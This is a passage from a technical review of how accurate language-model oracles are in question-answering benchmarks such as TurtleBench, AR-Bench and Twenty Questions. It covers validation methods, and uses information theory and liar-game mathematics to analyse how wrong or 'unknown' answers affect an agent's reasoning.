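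A more targeted method is to run the contradiction check before each reply reaches the agent. If the new reply contradicts earlier ones, the program sends the questions involved to a stronger model, along with the hidden truth but not the earlier replies. If an earlier reply was wrong, the program tells the agent which one and corrects it. The stronger model is called only when replies conflict, and the oracle doesn't have to repeat a mistake to stay consistent. But the check misses errors that are consistent with each other, so benchmark designers still have to compare a sample of replies with human labels.

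## Measuring an oracle's accuracy against human labels

To measure accuracy, researchers collect a set of questions, have people answer them using the hidden truth, and count how often the oracle gives the same answer. For situation puzzles, published accuracy ranges from below 70% to 96%. Part of this range is due to differences between models, but much of it is due to which questions the researchers chose.

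### TurtleBench: guesses from real players

After the complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rulings, Yu and colleagues labelled 4,448 of the players' more than 26,000 guesses. They then tested the models on these and dropped every guess that all the models had judged correctly. This left 1,699 guesses, which a second check of the labels reduced to 1,532. Both the labels and the accuracies below count "unknown" as "incorrect". Zero-shot models received only instructions, while two-shot models also received two solved stories with sample guesses.

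| Model | Chinese, zero-shot | Chinese, two-shot | English, zero-shot | English, two-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 89.5% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| o1-preview | 84.4% | – | 82.9% | – |
| Qwen-2-72B | 82.9% | 85.1% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| Moonshot-v1-8k | 82.1% | 84.1% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.8% | 81.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 68.4% | 76.4% |
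| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.3% | 79.4% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| o1-mini | 73.7% | – | 75.1% | – |

These models are all from 2024. Six of the nine did worse in English without examples, DeepSeek-V2.5 by more than 11 points. Both Llama models and o1-mini improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oracle that players had complained about, came second in Chinese without examples and first with them.

Dropping the easy guesses lowered every one of these scores. The team removed 2,749 guesses (4,448 minus 1,699), and each of them would have counted as a correct answer for every model. GPT-4o judged about 1,343 of the remaining 1,532 correctly. With the easy guesses back in, its accuracy would be

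$$\frac{1{,}343 + 2{,}749}{1{,}532 + 2{,}749} \approx 95.6\%.$$

The same calculation raises o1-mini from 73.7% to about 90.6%, so its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrinks from 14 points to 5. The calculation ignores the 167 guesses that the team discarded at the second check. The filter makes sense for comparing models, since a guess that every model gets right can't distinguish them. But the higher figure is the right one for estimating how often an oracle misleads its players. Even by that figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wrong on about one guess in 22. Players had up to eight guesses per story, so a regular player would have received a wrong ruling every few stories.

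The filter also favours newer models. Any guess that one of the original models misjudged stayed in the set and lowered that model's score. A newer model may misjudge some of the 2,749 dropped guesses, but those errors won't lower its TurtleBench score.

### AR-Bench: 200 questions from GPT-4o

For AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 questions that GPT-4o had asked about the situation puzzles and labelled the answers by hand. They limited the number of questions from any one puzzle and kept the easy ones. They also ran four of the models on TurtleBench.

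| Oracle model | AR-Bench questions | TurtleBench, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.5% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 92% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5% | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest QwQ-32B as a cheaper oracle. It made 16 errors on this set, twice as many as Llama-3.1-405B, the model that AR-Bench uses.

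A sample of 200 leaves considerable uncertainty. If an oracle answers a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ questions correctly, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.96$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 92% to 98%. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 8%, or an average of 0.5 to 2 wrong answers over AR-Bench's 25 questions. Narrowing the margin to about ±1 percentage point would take about 1,500 questions. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but an oracle that misreads one puzzle's hidden truth may get several questions about that puzzle wrong, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

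Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on TurtleBench to its human players' guesses, which are more varied and ambiguous than GPT-4o's questions. GPT-4o's questions stay close to the facts in the hidden truth. In one story, a wife wants a divorce after her husband's phone connects automatically to her best friend's WiFi. One player's guess, "Thomas revealed some kind of habit", is labeled correct, although it is unclear which habit the player meant. The lack of easy guesses is another reason for the lower accuracy, and perhaps the larger one. By the calculation above, it alone accounts for about 8 points of the difference for GPT-4o.

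In this test, when the prompt told the models to reason step by step, Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy on TurtleBench fell from 84% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 86% to 64%. More than half of TurtleBench's guesses are labeled "incorrect", so an oracle that rejected every guess would have been more accurate than Llama. The program probably failed to find the verdict in many of the longer replies, since poor reasoning alone is unlikely to produce a score as low as Llama's.

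### SPLAT: how far people agree with each other

In the SPLAT study, Chen and colleagues compared oracles with the three people who answered each puzzle's questions, instead of with a single set of labels. The questions came from games with Llama-3-70B as the agent and WizardLM-2 as the oracle, and the people gave 2,271 answers in total. Agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match:

| Pair | Easy | Medium | Hard |
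|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92.9% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| WizardLM-2 and a person | 84.2% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3-70B and a person | 80.2% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| WizardLM-2 and Llama-3-70B | 82.2% | 78.8% | 72.1% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that WizardLM-2 agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other is roughly true for medium and hard puzzles, but not for easy ones. On easy puzzles, the model disagreed with a person on 15.8% of answers, more than twice the rate between two people.

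An oracle can also score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. When two people out of three give one answer and the third gives another, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but an oracle that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three people. On the hard puzzles, the human agreement figure implies a split of this kind on about 10% of questions. An oracle that always gave the majority answer would then agree with individual people about 96.6% of the time, well above WizardLM-2's 90.2%.

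### Twenty Questions: a large test with small models

Much larger datasets exist for Twenty Questions. *Playing Dialogue-Based Games with Large Language Models* (Polly, 2024), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested twelve small models as oracles on 16,921 questions that people had asked in real games, each with answers from three labellers. The model received the hidden concept and a single question, and the program took whichever of "yes" or "no" the model gave the higher probability as its answer, so no reply could have an invalid format.

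Polly's main measure is the F1 score for "yes", which combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" to which the oracle replied "yes". Precision is the share of its "yes" replies that were correct. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On the roughly 8,000 questions where all three labellers agreed and considered the question good, Llama-3-8B had the best F1 score, 0.78, with an accuracy of 83.6%. Phi-3-mini had a slightly lower F1, 0.77, but a higher accuracy, 84.2%. When there were six possible replies, from "always" to "never" plus "irrelevant", the best model's accuracy was only 41%. Llama-3-8B's was 28%, because it replied almost exclusively "usually" or "never".

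The F1 score for "yes" can be misleadingly high when an oracle says "yes" too often. On the full test set, Gemma-2B said "yes" to 99% of questions and had an F1 score of 0.67, although its accuracy was only 51%. TinyLlama was more accurate, at 54%, but had an F1 score of only 0.47.

This weakness showed up in games. After Llama-3-8B was trained on yes/no labels, its F1 score on the agreed questions rose from 0.78 to 0.79, but its accuracy fell slightly. When it answered an untrained agent's questions, the agent won fewer games on all three word lists, and the agent's success rate on a list of common children's words fell from 16% to 2%. Polly found that the oracle too often said "yes" when the agent opened by asking whether the concept was a living thing. The agent then spent the rest of the game asking about animals and plants.

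### Newer models

The situation-puzzle figures above come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. The newer results, 96.0% for GPT-5.4 on Twenty Questions and 95.5% for GPT-5 on object properties, come from easier material with short hidden truths. Each was measured on 300 questions, so its uncertainty range is about five percentage points wide. Jiang and colleagues had three people label their 300 questions, and the range for their own oracle, Qwen3-14B, is about 90% to 96%, which includes GPT-5's score.

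*JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models give consistent answers about a described situation, uses an even smaller sample. To check the benchmark's answer key, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 48 questions and agreed with the key on 85.4% of them (95% interval 72.8% to 92.8%). Six of the seven disagreements were on questions that asked for a score. The model agreed with the key on 23 of the 24 yes/no questions, but with so few questions, the true agreement rate could still be only 80%.

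### Two oracles with the same accuracy

Suppose two oracles answer the same 200 questions about situation puzzles. The correct answer is "yes" for 80, "no" for 80 and "unknown" for 40. Each oracle makes 16 errors, so both are 92% accurate. All of Oracle A's errors are false unknowns, and all of Oracle B's are flipped answers.

| Correct answer | A: yes | A: no | A: unknown | B: yes | B: no | B: unknown |
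|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (80) | 72 | 0 | 8 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| No (80) | 0 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 0 |
| Unknown (40) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Recall for each category is the number of correct replies divided by the row total. For both oracles, it is 72/80 = 90% for "yes", 90% for "no" and 40/40 = 100% for "unknown". Recall doesn't distinguish the two oracles because it measures how often an oracle misses the correct answer, but not which wrong answer it gives.

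Precision does show the difference. Oracle A's "no" replies are all correct, but only 40 of its 56 unknowns (71%) are. Oracle B's unknowns are all correct, but 10% of its "yes" and "no" replies are false. Precision is also closer to what the agent needs, because the agent sees only the reply and has to decide how far to trust it. The simplest solution is to publish the whole confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate either measure.

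Recall is still useful for finding a category that the oracle often misses. If "unknown" is the correct answer to only 10 of 200 questions, an oracle that never answers "unknown" can reach 95% accuracy even though its recall for that category is zero.

Real oracles with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. On Polly's full test set, Gemma-7B-it was right 73% of the time and Llama-2-7B-chat 71%:

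| Oracle model | Accuracy | Recall for yes | Recall for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 73% | 52% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71% | 89% | 53% |

An agent playing with Gemma would wrongly rule out many true properties, while one playing with Llama would accept many false ones.

TurtleBench contains a similar pair of models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen-2-72B, whose accuracies in Chinese differ by one point. Llama accepted about 600 correct guesses and rejected about 650 incorrect ones, while Qwen accepted about 450 correct guesses and rejected about 820 incorrect ones. These counts are calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that F1 refers to the label "correct". Graders can also err mostly in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model grading legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time. The model rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases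 and did the reverse in 0.9%.

### How to validate an oracle

**Validation questions should come from the agents under test.** Their wording and difficulty vary between agents, so an oracle that handles GPT-4o's questions well may do worse with another model's. AR-Bench tested eight agents but took its validation questions from one. Zhou and colleagues have each model in TurtleSoup-Bench answer its own questions, so each model needs its own validation as an oracle.

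The sample should include awkward questions, since the agents will ask them. Polly's stricter test set leaves out questions on which the labellers disagreed, which biases measured accuracy upward, the opposite direction to TurtleBench's filter. Leaving them out raised Mistral-7B's accuracy with six possible replies from 32% to 41%. A benchmark can report accuracy both for all questions and for those with an agreed answer.

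**Collect enough questions in each category.** A random sample may contain very few unknowns. If there are 20 and the oracle gets all of them right, its true recall could still be as low as 84%. With 100 questions per category and 90 correct, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which is enough to detect a serious weakness. Researchers can then calculate overall accuracy by weighting each category's recall by how often an agent asks such questions:

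$$\text{accuracy} = w_{\text{yes}} R_{\text{yes}} + w_{\text{no}} R_{\text{no}} + w_{\text{unknown}} R_{\text{unknown}}.$$

An oracle with a recall of 95% for "yes", 95% for "no" and 70% for "unknown" would be right 92.5% of the time if "unknown" were the correct answer to 10% of an agent's questions. The same oracle would be right only 85% of the time for another agent if that share were 40%.

*JevBench* gets balanced categories by starting from a list of facts. A program decides which facts to include, a model turns them into a text, and fixed rules determine the correct answers. If a question depends on a missing fact, the answer is "unknown". The same method could produce hidden truths for an oracle test, but the questions would still have to come from agents.

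**Have two people label every question independently.** They should not see the oracle's reply, because it might influence them. Their agreement shows how clear the questions and rules are. Cohen's kappa corrects it for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both chose at random with their usual frequencies. If two annotators agree on 93% of questions and each uses the three categories 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, $p_e$ is 0.36 and kappa is 0.89. If they say "yes" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly, the same 93% gives a kappa of only 0.79, because they would often agree by chance.

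A second model can't replace the second human labeler. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. They agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the human average. That average was an unreliable standard, because the humans hardly agreed among themselves on this measure. Still, the result shows that several models can agree on ratings that people don't share.

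Models can still help find the questions that need more attention. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two models and two people grade answers to riddles. In one of its settings, the people disagreed on 27% of the answers the models disagreed on, about eight times the rate for the other answers. An oracle test could send such questions to a third annotator, while keeping a random sample to catch errors that both models make.

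**An oracle test should include more than one run.** *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini grade the same 200 responses twice at temperature 0, and the model classified seven of them differently the second time. An oracle test should report how many answers change between runs as well as the average accuracy.

Researchers can also test an oracle by rewording or negating its questions. A paraphrase should get the same answer as the original. Negating a question should swap "yes" and "no" but leave "unknown" unchanged. These tests need no new labels, so researchers can run them on thousands of questions, but someone must check that the rewording hasn't changed the meaning. *JevBench* had GPT-5.6 Sol assess 40 of its rewrites for this reason.

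The four main studies took these steps only in part:

| Step | TurtleBench, Yu and colleagues | AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues | SPLAT, Chen and colleagues | KIT thesis, Polly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from agents under test | No, from human players | From one agent | From one agent | No, from human players |
| Results by category | Only an F1 score | No | No | Full confusion matrices |
| Agreement between annotators | Labels checked twice, no figure | No figure | Three people, 93–94% | Three labellers, separate results where they agreed |
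| Repeated runs | One model, 65 guesses | No | No | No |
| Paraphrases and negations | Translation only | No | No | No |

Labelling takes the most work. Two annotators labelling 300 questions at a minute per answer need about ten hours in total. Repeated runs and reworded questions mostly take computing time, yet the four studies left these steps out most often.

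## What a wrong answer does to the agent's reasoning

How much a wrong answer harms the agent's reasoning depends on the type of error, the question it affects and what the agent believes about the oracle. A small example shows how a false unknown differs from a flipped answer.

### Sixteen explanations and four questions

Suppose an agent working on the dead man's letter has already established that the man faked his death. It doesn't yet know whether he was escaping from someone, whether others helped him, whether he now lives somewhere remote, or whether he wants his family to keep his secret. Each unknown has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 explanations, which the agent considers equally likely. It asks one question about each unknown. The correct answer is always "yes", and each correct answer rules out half of the remaining explanations.

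| Question | All replies correct | False unknown on helpers | Flipped answer on helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | 16 left | 16 left | 16 left |
| Was he escaping from someone? | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Did others help him? | 4 | 8 | 4, without the true one |
| Does he live somewhere remote? | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Does he want the secret kept? | 1, correct | 2 | 1, wrong |

After the false "unknown", the agent still has two possible explanations, one with helpers and one without, and one of them is true. It can guess and be right half the time, or it can use a fifth question to ask the same thing in different words.

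The flipped answer to the second question rules out the true explanation. The agent ends with a single candidate, in which the man acted alone. Any set of four answers fits exactly one of the 16 explanations, so the replies don't contradict each other, and the agent has no more reason for doubt than if every reply had been correct. It will fail unless it doubts the oracle anyway and has questions left to test that doubt.

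The wrong explanation still gets three of the four points right, but only because the agent had fixed its questions in advance. An agent normally bases each question on the earlier replies. If the oracle had flipped its answer to "Did he fake his death?", the agent would have gone on to ask who killed the man and who posted the letter for him.

### Channel capacity

Information theory measures this difference in bits. An answer that halves a set of equally likely candidates gives one bit of information, so finding one explanation among 16 takes four bits. To account for errors, researchers treat the oracle's reply as a message sent over an unreliable connection, called a noisy channel. *Adaptive Beam Alignment using Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation with Trained Questioner* (2026) uses this model to aim radio beams. The oracle answers yes or no correctly, but the channel sometimes changes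 the answer before it reaches the questioner.

The capacity of a channel is the most information per answer that a questioner can reliably get over a long series of well-chosen questions. It depends on the type of error. A lost answer is one that never arrives, as when a connection fails, so that the agent knows it has learned nothing. If the channel loses a share $e$ of the answers, or flips a share $p$ of them, the capacities are

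$$C_{\text{lost}} = 1 - e, \qquad C_{\text{flipped}} = 1 - H(p),$$

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H(p)$ is the information needed, per answer, to tell the agent which answers are wrong. When answers are lost instead, the agent needs no such information because it can see which ones are missing. For $p = 0.1$, $H(p)$ is about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 of the 1 bit that a yes-or-no answer can carry.

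| Share of answers affected | Bits per question, lost answers | Bits per question, flipped answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

An oracle that flips 10% of its answers gives the agent as little information as one that loses 47% of them. Finding one number among a million takes about 20 bits of information, which means roughly 22 questions if the oracle loses 10% of its answers and 38 if it flips 10%. An oracle that flips half its answers is no more useful than a coin toss. One that flips every answer is as useful as a perfect oracle, provided the agent knows this and reverses each reply.

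These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent knows how common they are. An agent that trusts every reply doesn't get 0.53 bits from an oracle that flips 10% of its answers, because it never looks for the errors. Capacity is also an upper limit. *Re-Search* (2026) proves a similar limit for any oracle, accurate or not: $T$ replies, each with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible values, carry at most $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits about the hidden truth. There is no corresponding minimum, so another answer may add nothing.

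### When "unknown" counts as evidence

When the oracle answers "unknown" but should have said yes or no, the agent can't distinguish that reply from a correct "unknown". If the agent treated it as an empty reply, it would lose only that answer. But where "unknown" can also mean "irrelevant", the reply suggests to the agent that it is on the wrong track.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the man's criminal past is part of the explanation, and asks about it. If this line of inquiry is right, the agent expects "unknown" with probability 0.1, since the hidden truth should settle most questions about an important topic. If the line is wrong, it expects "unknown" with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the line is right after an "unknown" is

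$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unknown}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.125.$$

A lost answer would have left the probability at 0.5, because a connection fails equally often whether the line is right or wrong. A false unknown is therefore worse than a lost answer whenever the agent expects more unknowns on wrong lines than on right ones.

The agent's calculation is correct. If its two reply probabilities are accurate, seven out of eight lines that get an "unknown" are wrong, and dropping them saves questions. The harm comes from also dropping the eighth, which is right. That harm is greater if the agent underestimates how often the oracle gives false unknowns. If the actual probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the agent should have calculated a 0.3 probability that the line was right, and the line would still have been worth another question.

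If the agent treats a second "unknown" on the same topic as independent evidence, the probability falls from 0.125 to 0.02. But if the oracle has misinterpreted the passage about the man's crimes, it will probably give the same reply to every question about them, so the second reply adds almost no evidence. An agent that gives both replies full weight will rarely return to the topic.

TurtleSoup-Bench's key-clue mark reduces this problem, because a marked "unknown" gives the agent no reason to abandon a line of questioning. When Zhou and colleagues removed the mark in the test described earlier, the score fell from 57.14 to 46.73, with losses in all three of its parts (logic, details and conclusion). An agent without the mark or any of the special planning steps scored 46.24, so those steps added only about half a point when the mark was missing.

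This test measures the effect of richer feedback, not of wrong answers. The oracle used the same rules for answering "yes", "no" and "unknown" in both conditions, and removing the mark made none of its answers wrong. Besides hiding information about relevance, removing the mark leaves the agent's record of important facts empty and takes away one of its two triggers for reconsidering the type of puzzle, the arrival of three new marked answers. The 10-point drop is evidence that these agents rely heavily on what the oracle tells them, but we can't use it to estimate how much a false "unknown" hurts performance.

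### Errors over a whole episode

If errors are independent, an oracle with 96% accuracy, like AR-Bench's, would answer 20 questions without an error in about 44% of episodes ($0.96^{20}$). At the same accuracy, it would answer the 30 questions of TurtleSoup-Bench without an error in 29% of episodes. To keep 90% of 20-question episodes free of errors, an oracle would need about 99.5% accuracy.

Errors are rarely independent, however. At 96% accuracy, an episode with 20 answers contains 0.8 errors on average. If the oracle misreads one puzzle in ten but answers every question about the others correctly, all the errors could fall in 10% of the episodes, with eight in each. The agent would have little chance of solving those puzzles.

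**Many errors do no harm.** A wrong answer about whether the man was left-handed doesn't matter if the solution doesn't depend on it. An error can also come too late to matter, because earlier correct answers have already settled the question. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, analyse a program that skips any yes/no question whose answer follows from earlier replies and never reconsiders a reply it has accepted. They measure the damage from a single error by the number of facts that end up wrong.

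The letter puzzle illustrates the result for simple implications. Take four true statements: the man faked his death, he staged the accident to do so, others helped him fake his death, and he faked it to escape. Each of the last three implies the first. Suppose the oracle would wrongly answer "no" to the first. If the program asks about any of the other three before it, the correct "yes" implies that he faked his death, so the program never asks the question the oracle would get wrong. If it asks about the faked death first, it accepts the "no" and infers that the other three statements are also false. When the order is random, the program loses all four facts a quarter of the time and none otherwise, an average of one fact per error.

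Gui and Shen prove that this average holds for all such simple rules. It is less reassuring for actual agents, which tend to start with broad questions rather than ask in random order. A wrong answer to a broad question rules out the most. The average can also rise when rules have several conditions. If $r$ rules share a condition and each has one other condition, an agent that gets a wrong "yes" to the shared one can lose a number of facts that grows with $\sqrt{r}$.

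The order of questions greatly affects how much error wrong answers cause, even when the share of wrong answers is the same. In a simulation, Gui and Shen had a program group 100 records that all described one publication, with 10% of the answers flipped to "different". When the program first compared every record with one fixed record, it wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs, compared with 45.8% when it asked in random order.

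**The location of errors matters as much.** The same study used answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was wrong on 6.6% of real pairs of citation records. When the program asked about the most similar pairs first, it ended with 0.85 wrong pairs per wrong answer. When the same number of errors was scattered randomly, the figure rose to 3.48. The model's errors were mostly on dissimilar pairs, which the program could skip by starting with the most similar ones.

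Situation puzzles probably have the opposite pattern. Questions about plain facts in the text are easy for the oracle but seldom decide the outcome. The decisive questions are about intentions, hidden identities and events that aren't what they seem, and the oracle has to infer the answers. The two TurtleSoup-Bench errors described earlier, the flipped answer about the benefactors and the false "unknown" about the grandmother's intention, were both on questions of this kind. Zhou and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

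If oracles are commonly less accurate on decisive questions than on plain ones, average accuracy greatly understates the damage. Suppose an episode has 16 plain questions, which the oracle answers with 99% accuracy, and four decisive ones, which it answers with 84% accuracy. The average is 96%, but the chance that all four decisive answers are correct is only $0.84^4$, or about 50%. It would be 85% if the oracle answered every question with 96% accuracy.

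### Twenty Questions with lies

Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s. In the Rényi-Ulam game, one player thinks of a number and the other asks yes/no questions, knowing that a limited number of the answers may be lies. Beluhov (*Renyi-Ulam Games and Forbidden Substrings*, 2016) credits Alfréd Rényi with introducing the game in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam with rediscovering it in 1976. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes Ulam's version, in which the number is between one and a million. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Ulam asked how many questions it would take if the player answering could lie once or twice.

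For one lie, the answer is 25, a result that *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) attributes to Pelc. A short count shows why fewer can't be enough. With $q$ questions, each number can produce $q + 1$ different series of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could occur. No two numbers may share a series, and only $2^q$ series exist, so for $n$ numbers

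$$n(q+1) \le 2^q.$$

With 24 questions, a million numbers would need 25 million series of answers, but there are only about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, they need 26 million, and there are about 33.6 million. The 2007 paper gives a simple strategy that works with 25 questions.

The questioner succeeds by keeping each candidate until it contradicts two answers. In the example with 16 explanations, after four questions one fits all the replies and four others contradict exactly one reply each. Three more questions are enough to decide among these five, for a total of seven. Repeating every question and taking the majority answer is less efficient. To find one number among a million, asking every question three times would take 60 questions. Asking each question twice, and a third time only if the two answers disagree, takes at most 41.

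*The entropy of lies* (2018) describes a method in which later answers expose an earlier lie. The questioner searches for a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is less than 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is less than 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Suppose the number is 0.4 and the oracle falsely denies that it is less than 1/2. The questioner then tests only values above 1/2, so every truthful answer is "yes". A long run of "yes" answers suggests that the earlier answer was wrong, and the questioner goes back to it.

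### Why these strategies help little against a model-based oracle

The strategies assume either that the number of lies is limited or that errors are independent. A model-based oracle tends to repeat its mistakes, and in Ulam's game each repetition counts as a new lie, so the limit of one lie no longer holds.

Asking different questions helps if the mistake came from the wording of one question, but not if the oracle has misunderstood the hidden truth. For example, an oracle that wrongly believes the letter's writer is the dead man's twin gives exactly the answers a perfect oracle would give if that were true, so no series of questions can reveal the mistake.

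The most efficient strategies are also hard to use in practice because they rely on questions such as "Is it one of these three explanations?" In a situation puzzle, these become long compound questions, which agents may not be allowed to ask and oracles are likely to get wrong.

The theory fits scripted oracles much better. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* includes a puzzle in which the agent has to find a heavy coin among 100 using a balance that gives one false answer in every ten queries. These false answers are part of the task, and an agent that knows the limit can plan for them.

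### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

*BrainKing*, a variant of Twenty Questions from 2024, tested how language models cope with lies. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?*, paired each hidden object with a similar one, such as a tiger with a leopard. GPT-4 answered the questions, and in the hard mode it gave two wrong answers based on the similar object. In further tests, the number of wrong answers rose to three and four. The table shows the share of objects that each model identified within 20 questions:

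| Agent | No deliberate errors | Two wrong answers | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9% | 78.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude 2 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8% | 63.7% | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 68.4% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.2% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% |

All of these models are now obsolete, and their absolute scores are only of historical interest. But every model lost accuracy with each additional error, and the first two errors lowered GPT-4's accuracy so much less than Claude 2's that GPT-4 overtook it.

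The hard mode's instructions warned the agent that some answers might be wrong, especially on details, and allowed it to propose a new guess. The first two columns therefore differ in their instructions as well as their errors, so comparing two, three and four wrong answers better isolates the effect of the errors. The paper also reports the average number of rounds, counting a failure as 30, but these figures are unreliable. It gives GPT-4's average with four wrong answers as 24.5, although the average could not have exceeded 23.75 even if every success had taken all 20 questions.

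More recently, *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) tested the effect of a single wrong answer. Vision-language models had to identify a hidden dress in a gallery of similar ones by asking yes/no questions. Wang and Mahjoubfar took successful runs in which the answers also supported the final choice, flipped one randomly chosen "yes" or "no", and let the model continue from there. Gemma4-31B still found the right dress in 59.1% of these runs, Qwen3-VL-235B in 51.5%, Qwen3.5-397B in 37.4%, Gemma4-12B in 33.8% and Step3-VL-10B in 29.9%.

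Some of these runs might have failed on a second attempt even without the flip, so the figures probably overstate the damage somewhat. The weaker models also had few successful runs to start from. But the agents had a chance to recover, since they could ask 20 questions and their instructions told them to keep checking if the evidence seemed inconsistent. In the largest galleries, with about 26 images on average, Gemma4-31B's successful runs took only seven turns, while guaranteed recovery from one lie among 26 candidates takes at least eight questions by the formula for Ulam's game. Letting Gemma4-31B reason at length didn't help. In the galleries with the most similar dresses, its recovery rate was 50.0% with reasoning and 54.5% without.

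Even an immediate correction doesn't undo all the harm of a false answer. In the executable games of Fan and colleagues, where the program corrected its false answer on the next turn, Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4 still lost 22–25% of their successes. A wasted question does much less harm. Huang and colleagues studied agents whose first question missed the information they needed but whose second question found some of it. These agents gathered sufficient information 0.89 to 1.09 times as often as agents whose first question had succeeded. The oracles in that test never gave false answers, and the comparison leaves out agents that missed twice, but the result is consistent with a false answer doing more harm than a missing one.

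Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, directly compare wrong information with no information, though with search results instead of yes/no answers. Their agents answered questions using a search tool that returned correct pages, misleading pages or nothing. On HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with correct pages, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8, in the same order. Both models did far worse with persistently wrong evidence than with no evidence. Part of the drop may come from agents that gave up after finding nothing relevant, rather than from agents that believed something false.

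These misleading results continued throughout the episode, a much harsher condition than an oracle that is wrong 4% of the time. When only the early results misled Qwen2.5-7B and later searches could return correct pages, it scored 39.1, well above its score without evidence. A single bad result at the start harmed GPT-4o's performance much less than Qwen2.5-7B's. An agent can correct a misleading search result more easily than a wrong one-word answer, because it can compare the names and dates on different pages.

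### Whether the agent should doubt the oracle

One could argue that an occasional wrong answer makes the test more realistic, because a good agent should notice a faulty oracle. People give wrong answers too, and an agent that believes everything it hears will be of limited use to them.

Children seem to allow for unreliable evidence. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys, some of which didn't always work. The children often tried a failed key again on the same box. In the model that fitted them best, a failure makes a rule less likely but doesn't eliminate it. If a rule predicts that a key will open a box, and the child believes that correct keys work 80% of the time, the key still has a 20% chance of failing under that rule.

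But this tolerance improved the fit only in a model that could also generate new rules. Similarly, an agent in a situation puzzle that suspects a wrong answer probably needs another explanation to test, or it will just repeat its questions.

Doubting the oracle also takes extra questions. Protection against one lie raises the number needed from four to seven in the example with 16 explanations, and from 20 to 25 for a million numbers. If the oracle is reliable, those extra questions are wasted, and a sceptical agent may run out of rounds before a trusting one does.

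In situation puzzles, doubting the oracle too much is particularly harmful because the correct answers are supposed to be surprising. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance that the man was alive when the authorities declared him dead, and the oracle answers that he was. If the agent assumes that the oracle flips 4% of its answers, it should raise the probability to 73%. If it assumes 20%, the probability rises to only 31%, and the agent may keep looking for explanations in which the man is dead.

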